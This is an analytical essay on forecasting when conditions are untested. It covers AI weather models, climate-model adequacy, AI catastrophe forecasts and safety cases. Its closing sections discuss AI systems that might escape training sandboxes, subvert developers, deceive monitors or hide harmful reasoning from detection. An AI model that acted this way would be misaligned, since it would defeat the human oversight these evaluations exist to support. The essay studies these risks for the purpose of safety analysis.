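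Sun and colleagues tested one fairly old network and one type of extreme, though they expect the result to apply to other AI weather models that learn in the same way. Newer models do better on storms that occur in practice. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) evaluated three of them on 178 tropical cyclones and found that the two in operational use improved cyclone forecasts in several respects. Their advantage over a leading conventional ensemble was larger near cyclones than globally. These results are good evidence about storms like those in the record, but withholding the strongest storms from training is a harder test.

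A storm can also be rare because of its path rather than its strength. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather, another AI weather model, predicted cyclone tracks better than conventional models overall but did worse on the rare storms that turn suddenly.

### Adequate for what?

The version of FourCastNet trained without strong storms predicted a hurricane's path well, but it would be dangerous to rely on it for the hurricane's strength. The philosopher Wendy Parker has argued that models in general should be judged by whether they are adequate for a particular purpose. Asking whether a climate model is true is pointless, since every model simplifies, and asking which one is best is too vague. Knutti and colleagues adopt this view, so they choose different measures of skill for different forecasts. For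 Arctic sea ice, for example, they look for models that simulate a realistic amount of ice today.

The difficulty is establishing that a model is adequate before the outcome is known. Hurricane forecasters can do this by counting past successes, but climate scientists have to argue from their understanding of which processes matter, and Knutti and colleagues admit that the resulting confidence is partly subjective.

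Roman Frigg, Leonard Smith and David Stainforth think that no current model is adequate for some purposes. They criticised British projections from 2009 that gave probabilities for the climate decades ahead in squares 25 kilometres across. They accept that greenhouse gases are warming the planet, but argue that a small error in a model's equations can grow until its detailed probabilities are badly wrong, just as a small error in measuring today's weather can ruin a forecast for next month.

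A toy system shows how quickly a small error in a model can grow. The system starts with a number between 0 and 1, and at each step it doubles the number, adds 0.001 and drops any whole part. A model that leaves out the 0.001 is off by only 0.001 after one step, but after *n* steps it is off by 0.001 × (2ⁿ − 1), which is about a quarter of the whole range by the eighth step. Measuring the starting number more precisely wouldn't help, and neither would running an ensemble from slightly different starting numbers, because every run would leave out the same 0.001.

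Eric Winsberg and William Goodwin replied that such examples prove only that errors can grow like this, and that nobody has shown they do so in climate projections. They added that climate projections concern long-run statistics rather than the exact path of the weather. The toy system supports this second point, because from almost any starting number, values above 0.9 turn up 10% of the time in the long run, with or without the 0.001.

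The disagreement therefore depends on whether a missing process changes the long-run frequencies or only the path. The 0.001 does not change the frequencies, but a process that affects clouds may. When modellers changed how they represented clouds between the fifth and sixth generations of models, the best estimates from the eleven constraints moved by 12% on average, and the ranges widened by half. These shifts make precise probabilities hard to justify, but they don't make the projections useless. The estimates are also for a global average, and a forecast of rare local extremes would have less support.

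### What AI forecasters could copy

The experiment on hidden storms is the easiest check to apply to AI. A company with records of minor and serious incidents could fit its forecasting method to the minor ones alone and see whether it predicts the serious ones. It should also copy the control by doing a second run with the same number of incidents removed at random instead. Otherwise it can't tell whether the forecast got worse because the serious incidents were missing or because there was less data. The result for storms suggests grouping incidents by cause as well as by severity. A record of agents deleting files by mistake may be of little use in forecasting when agents will deceive their monitors, even if the damage is similar.

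With some computer time, forecasters of AI progress could run a perfect-model test. They would generate an artificial history from one model, fit the other models to the early years of that history, and compare their forecasts with the later years. For example, they could generate the history from the accelerating curve for AI time horizons. A forecaster who used the steady curve would fit the early data well but predict that AI would reach a work-year horizon two years later than it does in that history. A test like this would show how many years of data forecasters need to tell such models apart.

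The independence weights would also be useful. Kwa based his model of AI progress on the AI Futures model, so the two should probably get less combined weight than two independent models. The skill weights would be harder to estimate, because few outcomes are available for scoring the models.

Emergent constraints need far more models than the field has. With only four models, a correlation must exceed 0.95 to be significant at the usual 5% level, compared with 0.48 for the 17 models Hall and Qu used. Climate scientists have found it unreliable to substitute versions of one model with different parameters, though thousands of these would be easy to create. Williamson and colleagues describe a cloud feedback that correlated strongly with climate sensitivity across versions of one model but not across a set of separately built models, because the relationship came from that one model's structure.

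Trained AI systems, unlike models of AI progress, exist in large numbers. Miller and colleagues found, across thousands of networks, straight-line relationships between accuracy before a shift and accuracy after it, which closely resemble an emergent constraint. A company could try the same with failures by plotting the rate in real use against the rate in testing for each past release. But a new release may be more capable than all the earlier ones, or better at recognising tests, and would then fall outside the range of the data used to fit the line.

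The evidence that exposed the hot models is the hardest to reproduce for AI forecasts. Climate scientists could compare those models with the last ice age, when the climate was very different but obeyed the same physics. Sun and colleagues suggest using physics in a similar way for storms, by having a conventional model generate realistic cyclones stronger than any on record and training the AI weather model on them. Testers can build artificial situations for AI agents too, but they have no established theory for predicting whether an agent would behave the same way in a real one. Forecasts of AI systems that run research without people also can't be checked against the past, because there is no earlier episode to reconstruct.

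## Weighting forecasts that depend on untested conditions

Nobody can check a forecast about AI systems that run research without people, but a forecaster can break it into parts and see which of them have evidence behind them. The parts are the probability of the condition, the probability of the outcome if the condition holds, and the chance that the forecasting model fails under that condition. Let *C* be the condition and *X* the outcome. Suppose the forecasting model gives *X* a probability of *m* under the condition, *q* is the chance that the model fails there, and *f* is the fallback, the probability to use if it does. Then

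$$P(X)=P(C)\,[(1-q)\,m+q f]+P(\text{not }C)\,P(X\mid \text{not }C)$$

The part in brackets is the formula for flawed arguments, applied to one branch of the forecast.

The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. If these are the only two possibilities and both forecasts are sound, the overall risk is 4% when rapid progress has a 25% chance and 6.8% when it has a 60% chance. The rapid scenario, which nobody has observed, contributes 2.5 of the 4 percentage points in the first case and 6 of the 6.8 in the second. A forecaster who publishes only the overall risk hides how much of it comes from the rapid scenario.

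Now suppose there is a 30% chance that the 10% forecast fails. The table shows how the result depends on the fallback.

| Fallback | Risk with rapid progress | Total, 25% chance of rapid progress | Total, 60% chance of rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7.0% | 3.3% | 5.0% |
| 2% | 7.6% | 3.4% | 5.4% |
| 10% | 10% | 4.0% | 6.8% |
| 50% | 22% | 7.0% | 14% |

If rapid progress has a 25% chance, a critic who replaces the 10% with 0.1% still gets a total of 1.5%, nearly all of it from the slow scenario.

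Evidence about the condition will arrive first, since everyone will know by the end of 2030 how fast AI has progressed. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 said that progress by 2030 could level off, speed up dramatically or do anything in between, according to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026). To estimate *q*, a forecaster can look at how often similar methods failed when conditions last changed, as several climate constraints did when applied to a new generation of models. But a failure rate from years without rapid progress is probably too low, because rapid progress could both raise the risk and make the methods for estimating it fail. There is less evidence for the fallback than for either the condition or *q*.

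### Why a conditional forecast is not a causal one

The gap between LEAP's 2% and 10% doesn't show that a government could reduce the risk by eight percentage points by slowing AI down. Progress might be slow because the technology is harder than expected, and that world could differ in many ways from one where a law slows progress that would otherwise be fast. The institute claims only that its scenarios "partially identify" the additional risk from rapid progress.

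In Astral Codex Ten's election example, a bad economy may be more likely if the Democrats win, but only because a bad economy that had already begun helped them win. The same thing could happen with AI policy. LEAP's median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Suppose such a restriction halves the risk of catastrophe wherever it applies, but governments mostly impose it when they see danger. Catastrophe could then still be more likely with a restriction in place than without one.

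| Type of world | Share of worlds | Chance of restriction | Risk without it | Risk with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 20% | 80% | 10% | 5% |
| Safe | 80% | 10% | 1% | 0.5% |

A restriction in every world would lower the average risk from 2.8% to 1.4%. Yet the average risk is 3.5% in worlds with a restriction and 1.5% in worlds without one. Both of these figures are correct conditional forecasts, but comparing them could wrongly suggest that restrictions more than double the risk. Statisticians write the conditional probability as *P*(*X* | *C*) and the causal one, the probability of *X* if someone brings *C* about, as *P*(*X* | do(*C*)).

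Conditional forecasts are also hard to score, because a forecast can be tested only if its condition occurs. LEAP's median expert expected Americans to report $46 billion of cybercrime losses to the FBI for 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid, compared with nearly $21 billion in 2025. AI progress can't be both slow and rapid over the same period, so at most one of these forecasts can be tested.

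### AI forecasters in a replayable world

AI forecasters can answer thousands of conditional questions quickly and cheaply, but that doesn't help if they misunderstand the questions. Astral Codex Ten reports that the institute tested this in about 2025 and found that AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and seemed not to fully grasp the concept. A year or so later, the institute's experts still rated them below top superforecasters on such questions and expected gradual improvement rather than a sudden jump. Telling an AI forecaster to assume fast AI progress doesn't work well either, because it raises its estimates on every question about AI without working out what would follow from the assumption.

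One way to approximate a causal forecast is to combine many conditional ones. Ten yes-or-no facts about the background give 1,024 combinations, and an AI forecaster could compare the outcome with and without a policy in each. At least one company does something similar, though there are no studies of how well it works. The list of facts must include the ones that matter. In the example above, the method would fail unless someone thought to ask whether the world was already dangerous.

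To score causal forecasts, researchers need to run the same world twice, with and without a change. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) did this in *ForecastBench-Sim* using Freeciv, a strategy game in which rival civilisations build cities and fight. They gave AI systems a report on a game at turn 60 and asked about its state 30 to 210 turns later. For the causal questions, they copied the saved game, changed one thing in the copy and let it continue. In one experiment they switched a civilisation's government to a republic, and in another they added 500 gold to its treasury.

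All nine AI systems in the comparison forecast the altered games better on average when the question mentioned the change, by 0.013 to 0.062 points. In a control, Lee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 conditional questions whose condition changed nothing, and its Brier score only changed from 0.169 to 0.165. With the real switch to a republic, the score was 0.360. The system was evidently reacting to the content of the condition rather than to the word "if". But 0.360 is worse than the 0.25 a forecaster gets by always answering 50%, so the control is not evidence that the reaction was accurate.

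The game also produces many extreme outcomes. Forecasters had to name an amount that a civilisation's treasury would have only a 10% chance of ending up below. In a companion analysis that Lee and colleagues cite, about half of the treasuries ended up below that amount for forecasts made 180 to 210 turns ahead. An AI forecaster with similar errors about the real world would badly underestimate the chance of a collapse.

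Freeciv has fixed rules and its computer opponents follow scripts, so Lee and colleagues caution that skill at the game may not carry over to worlds with adaptive adversaries. They also haven't yet released questions about conditions that arise naturally in the game. Those questions are needed to measure how often AI forecasters confuse a conditional question with a causal one.

### A safeguard that costs 1% of the loss

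Suppose a catastrophe would cost 100 units, and a government can pay 1 unit for a safeguard that halves its probability, *p*. The expected cost is 100*p* without the safeguard and 1 + 50*p* with it. More generally, if a safeguard costs a fraction *c* of the loss and removes a fraction *r* of the risk, it pays when

$$p>\frac{c}{r}$$

Here that is 0.01/0.5, or 2%. The next table compares the two options for LEAP's forecasts and those of the 2023 sceptical and worried groups. The 2023 groups forecast existential catastrophe, a narrower outcome than LEAP's, so the comparison is only an illustration.

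| Forecast | Probability | Expected cost without safeguard | Expected cost with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, 2023 | 0.12% | 0.12 | 1.06 |
| LEAP, slow progress | 2% | 2 | 2 |
| LEAP, 25% chance of rapid progress | 4% | 4 | 3 |
| LEAP, rapid progress | 10% | 10 | 6 |
| Worried group, 2023 | 20% | 20 | 11 |

A government that maximises expected value needs only one pooled probability. Disagreement within LEAP's range does not affect its choice, because the safeguard at least breaks even throughout that range. The 2023 groups disagree so much that the choice can depend on how the government pools their forecasts. It should buy the safeguard if it uses their arithmetic mean, about 10%, but not if it uses their geometric mean of odds, 1.7%. With a weighted arithmetic mean, it should buy unless it gives the sceptics more than 90.5% of the weight.

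The table also shows the value of settling a disagreement. With equal weights on the 2023 groups, the government should buy the safeguard. Research that first established which group was right would have an even chance of saving the 0.94 units that the safeguard wastes at 0.12%, so it would be worth up to 0.47 units. Research to choose between LEAP's 2% and 10% would be worth nothing for this decision.

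This calculation assumes that the safeguard halves the risk, which is a causal forecast that may also depend on untested conditions. If the safeguard removes only a fifth of the risk, the threshold rises to 5%, and a pooled probability of 4% no longer justifies the cost.

Roussos, Bradley and Frigg (2021), in *Making confident decisions with model ensembles*, object to pooling because it discards information about the state of the science. Pooling leads to the same choice whether a 4% probability comes from a century of records or from an average of guesses. They would trust an average only when the uncertainty is small, there are enough data to score the models, and different scoring rules give similar results. A defender of pooling can reply that the government must choose today, and that the spread still matters because it shows how valuable more research would be. This reply is sound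 if the weights are sound, but under an untested condition the weights are largely guesses too, and the 2023 groups show that a different pooling rule can be enough to reverse the choice.

### More caution when more is at stake

Roussos and colleagues prefer decision theorist Brian Hill's confidence approach, which replaces the single probability with nested ranges. A wide range deserves more confidence than a narrow one inside it, because it rules out less. The decision-maker judges how much is at stake and how much confidence those stakes require, then uses the narrowest range that provides that much confidence.

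In one example, an insurer is pricing a policy that pays $100,000 if a hurricane strikes Fort Lauderdale in a given year. The example uses invented outputs from ten models, with probabilities ranging from 0.61% to 0.92%. The insurer has to hold $100,000 in reserve at a cost of 5% a year, so the minimum price is $5,000 plus the expected payout.

| Method | Probability | Minimum price |
|---|---|---|
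| Weighted average of the models | 0.72% | $5,720 |
| Confidence approach | 0.76% | $5,760 |
| Average doubled for safety | 1.44% | $6,440 |

The insurer reaches 0.76% by starting from the best-scoring model's 0.70% and adding other models in order of score, which widens the range. It considers its stakes moderately high enough to call for medium confidence, which takes five models and gives a range of 0.68% to 0.76%. It then chooses the option with the best worst case, so it prices the policy as if the top of the range were true. Insurers told Roussos and colleagues that they do inflate averages by arbitrary factors. If twenty policies shared the same reserve, the three prices would be $970, $1,010 and $1,690, with the arbitrary factor producing the highest.

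The method can change whether a government buys the safeguard even when its best estimate stays the same. Suppose that estimate is the sceptics' 0.12%. The government would use that figure alone for a minor decision and decline the safeguard, but for a major one it might require a range of 0.12% to 4%. At the top of that range, the safeguard cuts the expected cost from 4 units to 3, so the government buys it. A government that starts from LEAP's 4% buys the safeguard whichever range it uses.

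Critics say cautious rules let speculative models dominate. If one model in the set puts the risk at 50%, the worst-case rule would justify spending up to 25 units on the safeguard, regardless of the other models' estimates. Roussos and colleagues can answer that the set need not include every model at every level of confidence. In their example, the narrowest high-confidence range would at first have ended at the output of a model developed for a different region. The modellers doubted that model, so the insurer moved the boundary between medium and high confidence, and no decision depended on the model.

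This answer works better for hurricanes than for AI. Even the insurer's widest range would have raised the price by only $160, while forecasts of an AI catastrophe differ by a factor of more than a hundred. The highest stakes also call for the highest confidence. Roussos and colleagues accept that when an ensemble is unreliable, this can require a range wider than any of its models support, in the extreme case one from 0 to 100%. The worst-case rule would then approve any safeguard that halves the risk and costs less than half of the loss.

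The result therefore depends heavily on the size of the set of models. Bradley, in *Catastrophe insurance decision making when the science is uncertain*, criticises prevailing theories for taking the set as given when choosing it is part of the problem. Averaging is also vulnerable to speculative models, as the earlier example of one high outlier among ten showed. But reducing an outlier's weight reduces its influence on an average, whereas under a worst-case rule a model has either full influence or none.

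### Choosing what does acceptably under every forecast

A government could also look for an option that does acceptably under all the forecasts, without ranking them. A common measure is regret, the difference between an option's expected cost and that of the best option under the same forecast. Buying the safeguard has a regret of 0.94 units at 0.12% and none at the other probabilities in the table, and its regret can't exceed 1 unit even if there is no risk. Declining has a regret of 4 units at 10% and 9 at 20%. A government that can tolerate 1 unit of regret should buy the safeguard.

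The main weakness of this approach is that such an option may not exist. If the safeguard cost 5 units, buying it would have a regret of 4.9 under the 0.12% forecast, and declining it would have a regret of 5 under the 20% forecast. The government would then have to decide which forecast to take more seriously, which is what it had hoped to avoid. It also has to decide which forecasts are plausible enough to include, so speculative models can influence this approach too.

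A supporter can reply that the calculation narrows the argument about the exact risk. At its original price, the safeguard is worth buying whether the risk is 4% or 20%, so only people who put the risk below 2% need convincing. The calculation also gives the government a reason to look for cheaper measures.

### Waiting for a trigger

The government might instead wait until 2030 and buy the safeguard only if progress turns out to be rapid. LEAP's median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 1% with rapid progress, so about nine of the ten percentage points of risk by 2100 would come after 2030. Suppose rapid progress has a 25% chance and the safeguard costs the same in 2030 as now. The table gives each plan's expected cost, first with LEAP's 2% for the slow scenario and then with the sceptics' 0.12%.

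| Plan | Slow-scenario risk 2% | Slow-scenario risk 0.12% |
|---|---|---|
| Buy now | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Buy in 2030 if progress is rapid | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| Never buy | 4.0 | 2.6 |

With LEAP's figures, waiting loses only a little protection before 2030, because the safeguard breaks even in the slow scenario. With the lower figure, the safeguard would probably be wasted, and waiting saves 0.6 units. Waiting is then better than buying now unless the chance that the government would fail to act during rapid progress is about two in three or higher.

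A good trigger has to appear early and be highly informative about the later danger. Between May 2022 and October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk to find near-term questions that would be informative about extinction from AI by 2100. It found initial evidence that structured interviews produce more useful questions than the usual methods.

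In August 2026, OpenAI put on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns from rewards, while it gathered evidence from smaller runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary is a false alarm, OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity. The smaller runs are useful but can't fully test the largest one, since new behaviour might appear only at the larger scale.

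*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) compares waiting for danger before stopping to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even if the driver knows where the edge is, the brakes may work more slowly than expected. Companies can also change their triggers for stopping. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Mowshowitz) describes the third version of Anthropic's safety policy as a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because the company can alter it at any time.

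The best reply is to set the trigger early enough to install the safeguard in time, and to give control of the trigger to someone who doesn't gain from continuing. If a dangerous capability doubles every five months and the safeguard takes ten months to install, the trigger should be at a quarter of the dangerous level. If the capability doubles every two and a half months, the trigger should be at a sixteenth. An early trigger will cause more false alarms, and Westover acknowledges that pausing for too long could let an adversary build powerful AI first, but would still rather slow down now, for example by barring companies from using AI systems less than six months old for AI research.

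Staged decisions work only if a warning arrives before the damage is done. Some of LEAP's forecasters expected smaller disasters to bring protective rules before a catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity, but others were less confident. If the catastrophe itself could be the first clear sign of danger, the government can't count on an earlier warning to trigger action.

### Safety cases and their untested assumptions

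A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965. Buhl and colleagues' *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use safety cases for high-stakes decisions, such as whether to release a system, and that regulators use them to check compliance.

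The method forces a developer to write down untested assumptions and deal with each one, though it doesn't remove them. Reviewers look for defeaters, which are reasons a claim in the argument might be false. The developer then tries to eliminate the hazard or, failing that, to reduce it. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that a named risk owner must decide whether to accept the remaining risk, and that the developer must keep revising the case until the system goes out of service.

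British safety regulation requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means a risk owner may stop adding safeguards when the cost of the next one is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. This is more demanding than an expected-value test. If the risk is 1%, the safeguard costs twice what it saves, and a regulator might well still require it. If the risk is 0.12%, it costs about 17 times what it saves, which is much easier to call disproportionate.

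High confidence in a safety case requires higher confidence in its parts. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined a seven-component fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks, in which every component had to be true. Having 95% confidence in the conclusion required 99.3% confidence in each component, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. They doubt that anyone could justify such confidence in judgements about uncertain future events. With fifty components, the requirement would rise to 99.9% for each. Separate arguments for the same claim would lower the requirement, as long as they didn't share a flaw.

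In September 2026, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases a goal to work towards, and conceded that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity. Several senior managers would review each case, and any one could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* adds that developers should set thresholds for blocking a run and track whether AI systems recognise tests. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, but OpenAI also requires a safety review before staff can use a system that has been in research, and another before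 release.

A good way to handle an untested assumption is to stop depending on it, as OpenAI did in one of its changes. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that the company can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during training. OpenAI therefore trains its frontier systems without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. It now assumes that a system can't reach the internet, rather than that it would behave well there, and it can test this new assumption every day. However, the next system may be better at escaping than the models doing the testing.

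Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision already made. They think AI safety cases rely too much on tests at the end of development. Engineers consider an aircraft safe because of careful decisions throughout its design, not just because it didn't crash in tests. Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case for an AI system capable enough to be dangerous, so commercial pressure will decide borderline cases.

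Outside reviewers can partly address this problem. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four of them on November 16, 2026, to complement its safety cases. Apollo Research will assess four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that OpenAI's systems have not attempted it during internal use, and that reasoning behind subversion would be detectable. Apollo will also publish a list of the questions it could not assess, although OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information.

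The claim about detectability deserves the most scrutiny because the evidence for two of the other claims depends on it. A clean record of internal use is weaker evidence if attempts at harm went undetected, just as the chatbot company's test is weaker evidence if its grader is faulty. If the systems can hide their reasoning whenever they intend harm, even a long clean record provides almost no evidence.
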